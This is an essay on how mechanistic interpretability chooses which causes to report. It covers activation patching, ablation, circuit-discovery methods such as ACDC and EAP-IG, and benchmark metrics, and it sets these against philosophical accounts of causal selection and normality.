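# Which causes should mechanistic interpretability explanations report?

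## How interpretability methods end up with too many causes

Mechanistic interpretability studies how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. A researcher picks one behaviour of a trained network, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, and looks for the parts responsible. This is usually done by intervention, which means changing one part, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the output changes. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the goal as a causal graph, a map of which parts influence which between input and output. Drawing that graph requires deciding which components to leave out.

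Choosing which causes to report is hard because many components make some difference to almost any behaviour, while a published explanation names only a few. Philosophers call this the problem of causal selection. They ask, for example, why people explain a fire by the match and not by the oxygen.

### Components that add to a shared stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it fits as the next one. Most language models today are transformers, which keep a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position in the text. The vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and each layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and points out that it is the sum of the original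 encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far.

Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head carries information from earlier positions to the current one, and its attention weights fix how much it takes from each. An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. Leaving some rescaling aside, the stream at the last position therefore ends up as

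final stream = token encoding + outputs of 144 heads + outputs of 12 MLP blocks

and a fixed linear map turns that sum into logits.

Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can easily replace one term with another. But the sum doesn't separate the terms relevant to a task from the rest. Every head adds something at every position on every input. Later components read a stream that includes all the earlier contributions, so changing one head in an early layer can alter what dozens of others add.

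### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching measures what a component contributes by swapping in its value from a different input. The field's standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Alongside this clean prompt the experimenter writes a reference prompt that differs in one respect and calls for a different answer. Changing the second "John" to "Mary", for instance, makes "John" the right completion. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out three runs:

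1. Clean run: run the model on the clean prompt and store the output of each component.
2. Reference run: run the model on the reference prompt and record the logits.
3. Patched run: run the model on the reference prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the value stored from the clean run, and let everything downstream recompute.

The usual score is the logit difference, LD, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Zhang and Nanda normalise it:

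patching effect = [LD(patched) − LD(reference)] / [LD(clean) − LD(reference)]

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means patching this one component fully restored the clean answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that LD is +3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the reference prompt and −1.5 in the patched run. The effect is then 1.5/6, or 0.25. Repeating the patched run for every component gives a table with one effect per component.

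The logit difference (LD) already excludes some causes. A component that raises the logits of both names equally does not change LD, even if the model would not produce a name at all without it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, count this as an advantage because it keeps components that help the model predict that a name comes next out of the results. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know why the model predicts Mary rather than John, but the experimenter still chooses to exclude these causes before running the experiment.

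The result also depends on the direction of the patch. The patched run above puts a clean value into the reference run, which tests whether the component is sufficient, in that setting, to restore the behaviour. Putting a reference value into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising, and they use a toy circuit to show that the two can give different results. If component C produces the clean answer only when A and B both have their clean values, noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so both look necessary. Denoising just one of them doesn't restore the answer, because the other still has its reference value, so neither looks sufficient. If C instead needs only one of the two, noising either one alone has no effect, so neither looks necessary, even though denoising either one restores the answer.

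A and B play equal roles in both toy circuits, but whether a researcher lists them as causes depends on which experiment the researcher ran. Philosophers use the term "overdetermination" for cases where either component alone is enough to produce the effect, and any formal definition of an actual cause must handle such cases.

### Ablation and the choice of replacement value

Ablating a component means overwriting its contribution during a run on the clean prompt to see what stops working. The kinds of ablation differ in what they replace that contribution with.

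Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, which introduced the IOI task, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the results noisy. They suggested this was because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of inputs, which removes whatever varies across those inputs and keeps whatever they share. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on a different input, so it amounts to noising.

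Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over sentences that have the same grammar but three unrelated names. If the head outputs a particular name, ablating it removes that name. If its output carries only the information that some name belongs here, the average carries the same information, so ablating the head has no effect. Mueller and colleagues warn more generally that the replacement value strongly affects which components look influential, and one can read every ablation as a comparison with an alternative that the researcher picked.

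Zhang and Nanda found a case in which the choice of replacement reversed the result. According to Wang and colleagues, head 0.10 (layer 0, head 10, counting from zero) helps with IOI. When Zhang and Nanda made their reference prompt by adding random noise to the encoding of the second "John", patching made 0.10 look harmful. This did not happen when they swapped the name instead. They suspect that the noise puts the early layers into states that real text never produces, so they recommend swapping names.

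### Attribution scores

Patching needs a separate run of the model for every component. For 144 heads that is no trouble. Connections between components are far more numerous: *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts them on the order of 10,000 in GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards. Researchers therefore often estimate the effect from gradients. Write a for a component's value on the clean prompt, a′ for its value on the reference prompt, and M for the score as a function of that value. Patching measures M(a′) − M(a). The gradient ∇M(a) gives the rate at which M responds to small changes around a, so

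attribution score = (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

is what the effect would be if M kept changing at the same rate all the way from a to a′. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, computed this score for all connections at once from two forward runs and one backward pass.

Attribution scores can be poor estimates of patching effects. On a small model that completes Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues found that the scores correlated only weakly with the true effects (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the term that a straight-line estimate drops, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. The curvature in H comes mainly from nonlinear steps later in the network, so inspecting the patched component alone does not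 reveal it. Correcting for it cut the error by up to 82 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and Wang still judge the estimates by how closely they match the results of activation patching.

Circuit discovery algorithms use attribution scores to prune a network down to a candidate explanation. Better scores make the ranking of components more accurate, but someone still has to decide how far down the ranking to keep components.

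### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues' 2022 IOI study was, as far as they knew, the largest attempt at the time to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from end to end. Across 100,000 example sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The researchers worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly affected the logit difference, then for heads that influenced those. They used path patching, a variant of activation patching in which the swapped value travels only along chosen connections. They identified 26 heads in seven classes.

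| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position just after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and mark the name as repeated |
| Induction heads | 4 | Mark the same repetition by another route, using the previous-token heads' output |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name, the subject (S) |
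| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to the same name and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Contribute little normally, and copy the name when the name movers are out of action |

Together these heads find the names, discount the one that occurs twice, and output the other. When all the other heads were mean-ablated, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference.

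Wang and colleagues did not expect the last two classes. They could only speculate that the negative heads hedge the model's predictions, which would limit the penalty in training when the model is confidently wrong. They discovered the backup heads by ablating all three name movers at once, which they expected to destroy the behaviour. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads changed their outputs and made up for almost all of what was removed.

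Researchers still use this example, even though the model itself matters less now. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the IOI circuit among the studies that extended circuit analysis to language models. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task as a test case, partly because there is so much earlier work to compare against. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an account of the circuit by GPT-5, whose overview reduces it to three main pieces: name movers, S-inhibition heads and a group of "generic" earlier heads. The overview omits the negative heads and the backup heads, so summarizing the explanation added a second round of selection.

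### The selection problem

The list of 26 heads contains no MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on them in their main experiments, and in early tests the model still performed well after losing any single block except the first. When they removed every MLP block after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The blocks are therefore causally relevant as a group, and the published circuit relies on them without including them. It also relies on the heads that handle grammar, whose function was preserved by design under mean ablation.

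Meanwhile, the circuit does include two heads that work against the right answer and eight backup heads that matter mainly when other heads fail. Wang and colleagues included as backups the heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2 per cent, a cut-off they called arbitrary. They add that the exact choice of backup heads makes little difference to how the circuit behaves, but this doesn't help decide which heads belong in the explanation.

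A mechanical rule is not obviously better. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its patching effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted prompts by swapping a name and measured the effect on the logit difference, they detected both negative name movers but only one of the three name movers. Every detected head belonged to the published circuit, so the detections were not noise. But an explanation built from them would include both heads that hinder the answer and omit most of those that write it. Zhang and Nanda concluded that finding the full circuit takes path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

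*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, phrases the question behind activation patching as "Which internal components, if changed, would change the model's output?" Taken literally, this question has far more correct answers than readers want. Reporting every component's measured effect would avoid having to choose among them, but the full network is already a complete causal graph of its own behaviour, and people need an explanation because that graph leaves nothing out. The measured effects also depend on the score, the direction of the patch and the replacement value, not just on the component.

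John Stuart Mill described the general form of this problem in the nineteenth century. According to *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* (Franklin-Hall, 2015), Mill called the full set of conditions an event needs its "total cause", and observed that people nonetheless pick out one or a few of them and call those the cause. A fire needs a lit match, something dry to burn and oxygen, yet people cite the match. Mill thought this choice "capricious" because speakers leave out conditions that their listeners will take for granted, and follow no scientific principle in doing so.

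Many later philosophers agreed and did not pursue the question. David Lewis, whose 1973 theory of causation rests on what would have happened otherwise, noted that people single out some causes and treat the rest as mere conditions, but wrote, "I have nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination." Woodward quotes this passage in *What Explains Causal Selection?* but disputes part of it. He accepts that causal relevance is distinct from selection. In a fire, both the match and the dry leaves are relevant, and people must already grasp this before they can select the match. But he denies that selection is arbitrary, because psychology experiments have found regular patterns in how people select causes, and several of those patterns look useful.

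Activation patching finds causal relevance in roughly Lewis's sense, by showing what the output would have been if a component had taken another value. Patching alone gives researchers no grounds for naming 26 heads instead of 20 or 100. On Mill's view, the only possible grounds are convenience, while on Woodward's, researchers can judge a selection by how well it serves its purpose.

### Which causes, and at what level

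Researchers decide how finely to describe causes as well as which causes to name, and the two choices are easy to confuse. The IOI study worked with attention heads, but it could have used whole layers, single neurons, or learned features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to some recognisable property and may spread across many neurons. Franklin-Hall calls the choice among causes "horizontal" and the choice of level "vertical". If a fire breaks out in a factory that normally keeps oxygen out, an investigator may well explain it by the presence of oxygen. Picking oxygen as the cause is a horizontal choice, and leaving out the individual molecules that fed the flames is a vertical one.

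For neural networks, the vertical question of which level to describe causes at is unsettled. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) argues that networks do not divide naturally into neurons or heads, since a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things. Franklin-Hall thinks it is a mistake to choose the level separately from choosing which causes to include, because whether a factor counts as background can depend on the level at which it is described. This point has some force for networks, since a head with five jobs may look like background to the IOI task when described as a whole, even though one feature in its output is specific to that task.

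Even so, settling the level would not settle the selection. A researcher who moves from heads to features usually gets a longer list of causally relevant items and has to choose among those instead. The horizontal question comes back at every level, and philosophers, psychologists and interpretability researchers have between them come up with five main answers to it:

- Report the smallest set of components that reproduces the behaviour, in keeping with the ideal of Mueller and colleagues that a good explanation covers the most general effects with the fewest non-trivial causes.
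- Report what departs from the normal, as people do when they blame a forest fire on the lightning and pass over the dry leaves.
- Report what differs between the case at hand and a chosen alternative, so that a gene explains a fly's red eyes when the comparison is with purple-eyed flies of another genotype raised in the same conditions.
- Report what serves the purpose of the explanation, for example the component on which it would be best to intervene.
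- Report what makes the behaviour most stable at the least cost in detail, which is Franklin-Hall's own proposal.

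## Reporting the smallest set that reproduces the behaviour

Most circuit research follows the first of these answers, usually without arguing for it. Under the definition in common use, given by Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, a circuit for a task is the smallest subgraph of the model whose behaviour on that task is faithful to the whole model's. This definition distinguishes causally relevant components only by the size of their effects. Researchers keep the components with the largest effects, adding more until the circuit behaves like the whole model. The definition has no separate category for background conditions. Applied to a fire, it would include the oxygen along with the match, because the fire needs both.

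One advantage of the rule is that researchers can apply it without a theory of what is normal for a network or what readers want to know. Another is that faithfulness is a number, so two groups that prefer different methods can run both on the same task and see which circuit comes closer to the model. Hanna and colleagues argue that faithfulness is also what justifies studying the circuit in place of the model, since a circuit that behaves differently could lead to wrong conclusions about the model.

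Counting components can also turn up things that behaviour alone would hide. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tracked how language models learn to match a verb to its subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". At points throughout training they ranked the neurons by a gradient-based score and counted how many they needed:

k₅₀ = the smallest k for which the top k neurons are at least 50 per cent necessary and 50 per cent sufficient

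The researchers measure necessity as the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when they mean-ablate the neurons. They measure sufficiency as how far the preference shifts towards the other verb when they set the neurons to the values they take on "The key to the cabinet". In the billion-parameter model Pythia-1b, accuracy was 99 per cent by training step 2,000 of 143,000 and still about 95 per cent at the end, but the set of neurons behind it kept changing. It had 42 members at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000, all of them among the earlier 42. By step 50,000 it had grown back to 41, including 20 of the 21. By pruning the final model further, Yao and colleagues reproduced most of the agreement behaviour with 18 neurons and one attention head.

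### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The formulas behind these judgements come mostly from the IOI study. Write F(C) for the average logit difference when the circuit C runs and everything outside it is ablated, and F(M) for the full model's. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, which was 0.46 for their 26 heads. Later work mostly uses a ratio, so that tasks with different scales become comparable:

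faithfulness = [F(C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

Here ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component ablated. If the ablation uses values from a reference prompt, F(∅) is the model's score on that prompt. A circuit with a value of 0 recovers none of the behaviour, and one with a value of 1 matches the model.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half the mechanism. In a case of overdetermination, where a model has two identical pathways and needs only one, either pathway alone is perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second requirement, completeness. For every subset K of the circuit,

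|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small,

where C \ K is the circuit with K removed. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage. Removing the first pathway from a circuit that contains nothing else leaves no circuit at all, while the model carries on with the second pathway, so the gap is large and the circuit fails.

Checking every subset is impractical because 26 heads have about 67 million of them. Wang and colleagues found small gaps when they tested random subsets and whole classes of heads. Their greedy search for the worst case found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. The best-known circuit in the field is therefore far from complete by their strictest test.

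Their third requirement, minimality, is weaker than the name suggests. For every component v in the circuit there must be some set K of other components such that

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

A component passes the test if removing it has an effect once the researcher has removed something else, even if removing it alone does nothing. The backup heads pass this way. Every head in the IOI circuit passed, some with an effect of only about 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

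Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit for comparison, leaving out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. It has 13 heads, half as many as the published circuit, and its gap to the full model was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the published circuit. Someone who wanted the smallest set that reproduces the behaviour would have to choose the naive circuit. Wang and colleagues preferred the larger one because random and class-by-class removals easily showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, although the greedy search found equally bad failures in both. "Reproduces the behaviour" can therefore mean reproducing what the intact model does or what it would do with parts removed, and here the choice of meaning determines whether the explanation includes 13 more heads.

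### ACDC

Researchers can't compare every possible subgraph, so in practice they use a procedure that should end up near the smallest one. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated what people had been doing by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, works on edges, the connections between components:

1. Start with the whole graph G as the candidate circuit H.
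2. Go through the components from the output back to the input. At each one, take an incoming edge and overwrite what it carries with the value from the reference prompt.
3. Measure how much further this moves H's predictions from the model's. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate.
4. If the increase is below a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it. Then try the next edge.

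The test at step 4 is

KL(G ‖ H without the edge) − KL(G ‖ H) < τ

ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small on a task where the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

The threshold τ limits the damage from each deletion but not the total, which can build up over thousands of deletions. The order in which ACDC tests edges also matters, because it tests each one on a graph it has already pruned. If either of two edges can do the other's job, deleting the first does no damage but makes the second indispensable, so the circuit contains whichever one the algorithm tested last. Conmy and colleagues treat the order as a setting for the user to choose, and in one of their experiments it changed the results.

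The threshold also determines which kinds of component appear. On IOI, ACDC recovered the negative name movers only when τ was very small. ACDC did not recover them at all when Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of KL divergence.

### EAP-IG

ACDC needs a run of the model for each edge, so for large models it is cheaper to rank all edges by attribution score and keep the best. The ordinary score relies on the gradient on the clean prompt alone, and where that gradient happens to be flat, an edge can have a large effect and still score near zero. Hanna and colleagues' method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts:

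EAP-IG score = (a′ − a) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇M(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), for k = 1 to m

The method blends the token encodings of the clean prompt, e, with those of the reference prompt, e′. As before, a and a′ are the values of the component that the edge comes from. The method takes the gradient at the input of the component that the edge leads to. Five blends (m = 5) were enough.

Selection then means choosing the number of edges, n. Hanna and colleagues built circuits with 30 to 1,000 edges, and with up to 2,000 when no smaller circuit was faithful. They aimed to keep at least 85 per cent of GPT-2 small's performance with 1 to 2 per cent of its 32,491 edges, but didn't always succeed. On IOI, measured by logit difference, EAP-IG circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from exact patching effects quickly passed 0.8.

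They ranked edges by absolute score because they wanted circuits to be complete. An edge that hurts the right answer therefore ranks as high as one that helps it by the same amount. They point out that ranking by signed score would give a better-performing circuit but leave out the components that work against the right answer.

The choice of procedure can greatly affect how much of a model's accuracy the circuit recovers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares ACDC and EAP-IG at equal circuit sizes on models above 160 million parameters. ACDC circuits recovered 79 to 99 per cent of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits recovered 2 to 15 per cent. It also sets τ separately for each model, trading circuit size against faithfulness.

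### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, work with features instead of heads. They train a second network to imitate the model's MLP blocks. Its features are easier to interpret than neurons, and most are inactive on any given input. For a single prompt, they draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs and the second network's errors, and its edges are the direct effects between nodes. A companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the public package *circuit-tracer* lets others draw such graphs for models with suitable features.

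Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so the graph needs heavy pruning. The procedure first takes the absolute value of every edge weight and rescales the weights so that those entering each node sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix A. Influence can also travel through intermediate nodes, so the next step adds up paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

B gives each node's total influence on the output. The procedure ranks the nodes by influence and keeps them, starting with the most influential, until they account for about 80 per cent of the total. A similar cut keeps edges that carry about 98 per cent of the remaining influence. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and say they picked them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

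The result is still too big to read at a glance, often with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers merge features into groups by hand. For example, when the model is completing an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers merge the three into one box in the diagram because only the word's first letter matters here. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed, and they describe the process as somewhat subjective.

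The researchers often leave out of their published diagrams parts that they call "boring" but necessary, such as features that indicate that the prompt is a maths problem. They deliberately don't measure whether the parts shown are enough to produce the behaviour. This seems to me a sensible way to explain something, but it no longer follows the smallest-set rule. They use that rule to prune the graph, then choose what to report from it by judging what is interesting.

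### Moving the threshold

A small example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the cut. Suppose a model has seven components whose effects on a behaviour simply add up to the full model's score of 1:

| A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.18 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Component D works against the behaviour. Going down the list in order of absolute size, four reasonable rules give four different explanations:

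| Rule | Components reported | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at 80 per cent | A, B | 0.80 |
| Stop at 85 per cent | A, B, C | 1.02 |
| Keep every effect above 0.10 | A, B, C, D | 0.84 |
| Keep every effect above 0.04 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.97 |

Every row describes the same model. The third explanation shows that something in the model opposes the behaviour, but a reader of the second would conclude that nothing does. The third circuit contains everything in the second and one more real cause, yet it would fail the 85 per cent test that the second passes.

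Ameisen and colleagues show the same thing with a real model. For one acronym prompt they give the size of the pruned graph at four thresholds, along with a completeness score, which here means the share of the influence on each node that the graph accounts for, weighted by the node's importance:

| Threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
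| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |

Going from the default to 0.95 more than quadruples the number of causes.

### Scoring circuits at every size

One reply is to stop choosing a cut. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, have each method produce circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and plot faithfulness f against size. Two areas summarise the curve, where k is the share of edges kept:

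CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk, from k = 0 to 1

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk, from k = 0 to 1

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the model's, and 0 is best. The benchmark has both metrics because earlier papers had used "faithfulness" for both properties.

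The two scores can lead to different circuits, so researchers still have to decide which score matters. In the seven-component example, ranking components by signed size, which leaves D until last, scores better on CPR: its average faithfulness over the seven circuit sizes is 0.96, compared with 0.86 for ranking by absolute size. The absolute ranking scores better on CMD because its average distance from 1 is 0.14, compared with 0.16 for the signed ranking.

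In the first results, EAP-IG did best on average across both scores. Patching each edge exactly, which EAP-IG approximates, did well for IOI on GPT-2 small (CMD 0.02) but badly on Qwen-2.5 (0.49). The benchmark team ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, but they also note that testing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

The team also trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit, so they could check each method against the right answer. They scored how well each method ranked the true edges above the others, with 1 as a perfect score. EAP-IG got 0.71. Plain attribution patching with mean ablation got 0.78, even though its CMD for IOI on GPT-2 small was much worse than EAP-IG's (0.29 against 0.03). These are different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a method can be better at matching the model's output and still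 be worse at finding the parts the model uses.

An open competition followed, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team combined the scores of several existing methods. Another kept the EAP-IG scores and changed how to select from them: it dropped edges whose scores switched sign between samples of the data, reserved a fixed share of places for positive edges, and solved for the best circuit as an optimisation problem instead of building it greedily. The third scored whole paths from input to output. For IOI the results were:

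| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (baseline) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Combined scores (hybrid) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Improved edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Path scoring | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

Random circuits have a CMD of 0.75 on GPT-2, so all four methods do better than chance there. A CPR of 2.43 means that, averaged over sizes and measured relative to the empty circuit, the circuits favour the right name more than twice as strongly as the model does. The circuits with the highest CPR are the ones that behave least like the model.

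The CMD differences between the leading methods are weak evidence of how well they find small circuits. Both areas weight all circuit sizes equally, so circuits with up to 2 per cent of the edges, the range Hanna and colleagues were aiming for, account for only a fiftieth of the total. A method that recovered nothing at any size up to 1 per cent and everything from 2 per cent on would have a CMD of about 0.015, as good as the leading methods. Averaging over the threshold avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but most of the score comes from circuits too large for anyone to publish as an explanation.

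### How neutral the rule is

Researchers applying the smallest-set rule choose different cut-offs, even though the rule's appeal was that it needed no view about which causes deserve mention. Hanna and colleagues use 85 per cent of performance, and Yao and colleagues use 50 per cent necessity and sufficiency. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses 5 per cent of edges in its main comparisons but also plots the full curves. Barez and colleagues list arbitrary thresholds among the limits of their own evaluation framework and say that thresholds will need calibrating by experiment. That would help, but an experiment can only calibrate a threshold against some goal, and the rule doesn't supply one.

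A fixed threshold does less harm when it is used to compare sets. Yao and colleagues apply the same 50 per cent standard throughout training, so they can learn something if the set halves in size between two checkpoints, even if 50 per cent has no special meaning. The threshold becomes a problem when a paper treats the members of one set as *the* causes of the behaviour.

Even with a curve, researchers still have to choose a reference prompt, a score and a unit. The reference prompt and the score determine what counts as the behaviour; in the MIB paper's words, "the metric defines the task". If the reference prompt replaces a name in an IOI sentence with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) prunes down to single neurons and finds that coarser methods keep components containing many irrelevant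 neurons. The smallest set of heads can therefore still include many neurons that the behaviour doesn't need. MIB puts different units on one scale by counting a neuron as a fraction of its component's edges, which is workable but still a convention.

The most promising way to choose the size of the set neutrally is to plot how well the behaviour is reproduced against the number of parameters kept, and look for a clear bend. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) looked for the parameters that let a model predict the next token from the current token alone. In models of up to a billion parameters, the match to true word-pair statistics stopped improving at roughly 10 million parameters, regardless of model size. In Pythia-1b, 0.17 per cent of the parameters (leaving out the token encodings) already gave a correlation of 0.96. Stopping near the bend is hardly arbitrary, since adding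 more parameters barely improves the match. Adding parameters eventually makes the match worse, because the full model has learned to predict better than word pairs allow, and its correlation is only 0.63.

Chang and Bergen had an unusually well-defined target, though, with a correct prediction for every possible input. Where the bend falls depends on the target. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) estimated which subgraph of each size best reproduces a model's full output. A small subgraph, mostly from early layers, was enough to reconstruct the few most probable tokens, but reproducing the whole distribution takes more components. Even a sharp bend doesn't identify the components, since several different circuits of the same size may be equally faithful.

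## Reporting what departs from the normal

The smallest-set rule doesn't separate causes from background conditions, so it can't explain why people blame a forest fire on the lightning and not on the dry leaves. In *Cause and Norm* (2009), Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argue that people select as causes the factors that depart from the normal and treat the normal ones as background, perhaps because the unusual factor is often the best one to intervene on. For a neural network, this would mean reporting the components that are behaving unusually.

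"Normal" has a statistical sense and a prescriptive sense in this literature, and *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) gives an example of each. A sunny winter in Oregon is statistically abnormal because winters there are usually overcast. A police officer who denies a suspect their rights acts abnormally in the prescriptive sense, even if most officers do the same. Both senses affect people's causal judgements in the same direction, so Icard and colleagues treat them as parts of a single notion of normality, but they leave open how the two combine.

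### The missing pens

In the best-known experiment, people read about a receptionist in a philosophy department who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are supposed to buy their own, but both groups take them. One Monday an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

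Readers tend to say that the professor caused the problem. In a second version, professors are also allowed to take pens, and readers are significantly less inclined to say so. Who took what and how often each group takes pens are the same in both versions, so the rule must account for the change. The two kinds of normality conflict in a third version, where assistants are allowed to take pens but never do, and professors are forbidden to take them but always do. Readers still mostly name the professor, even though the assistant's act is the rare one.

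All of these stories need both causes, since one missing pen would have done no harm. Icard and colleagues wanted to know what happens when either cause would have been enough. They gave 480 people one of four stories about Suzy, who always follows the rules, and Billy, who either follows or breaks them. In one story both walk into a room and set off a motion detector. For some readers the detector needs two people in the room, and for others one is enough. Readers then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy caused the detector to go off. A second experiment, with another 480 people, used improbable events in place of broken rules. The average ratings were:

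| Cause being rated | Both causes needed | Either cause enough |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Breaks the rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Probable event | 4.58 | 4.67 |
| Improbable event | 5.58 | 3.89 |

People rate an abnormal cause higher when the outcome needs both causes, and lower when either is enough. For broken rules, the second effect was smaller (0.93 points against 2.24), but it was about the same size in all four stories. It is also hard to explain as blame, because Billy behaves equally badly whether the detector needs one person or two, yet breaking the rule raises his rating when it needs two and lowers it when it needs one.

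The reversal complicates the advice to report the unusual. Woodward describes a possible reason for it, which he credits to the psychologist Patricia Cheng. When either of two diseases could produce a patient's symptoms and the doctor doesn't know which is present, the sensible guess is the more common one. People may carry this habit over to cases where they know both causes were present. If so, interpretability researchers have little reason to copy the pattern, because they can look up which components were active.

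### Ranking possibilities by normality

Halpern and Hitchcock formalized the idea in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013). They start from a causal model, in which variables stand for events and equations give what would happen if someone changed one of them. The equations don't distinguish the lightning from the dry leaves, because the fire depends on both. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore rank possible worlds, or complete ways things could have gone, from more to less normal. They grade each cause by the most normal world in which changing it prevents the fire. A summer with dry leaves and no lightning is more normal than a summer with lightning and no dry leaves, so the lightning is the better cause. Under this definition, causation comes in degrees, and what people call "the" cause is the one with the highest grade.

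Halpern and Hitchcock were motivated partly by disagreement among philosophers. A homeowner goes on holiday in hot, dry weather, the neighbour doesn't water the flowers, and the flowers die. Some philosophers count the weather as a cause but not the neighbour's inaction, and others count both. On Halpern and Hitchcock's account, the two sides can accept the same equations and still disagree about the causes because they disagree about which possibilities are more normal.

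Halpern and Hitchcock deliberately leave others to decide which norms should shape the ranking, so their definition rules out few selections by itself. In a network, activation patching provides something like the equations. Two researchers could agree on every patching effect and apply the definition correctly, yet publish different circuits because they chose different norms.

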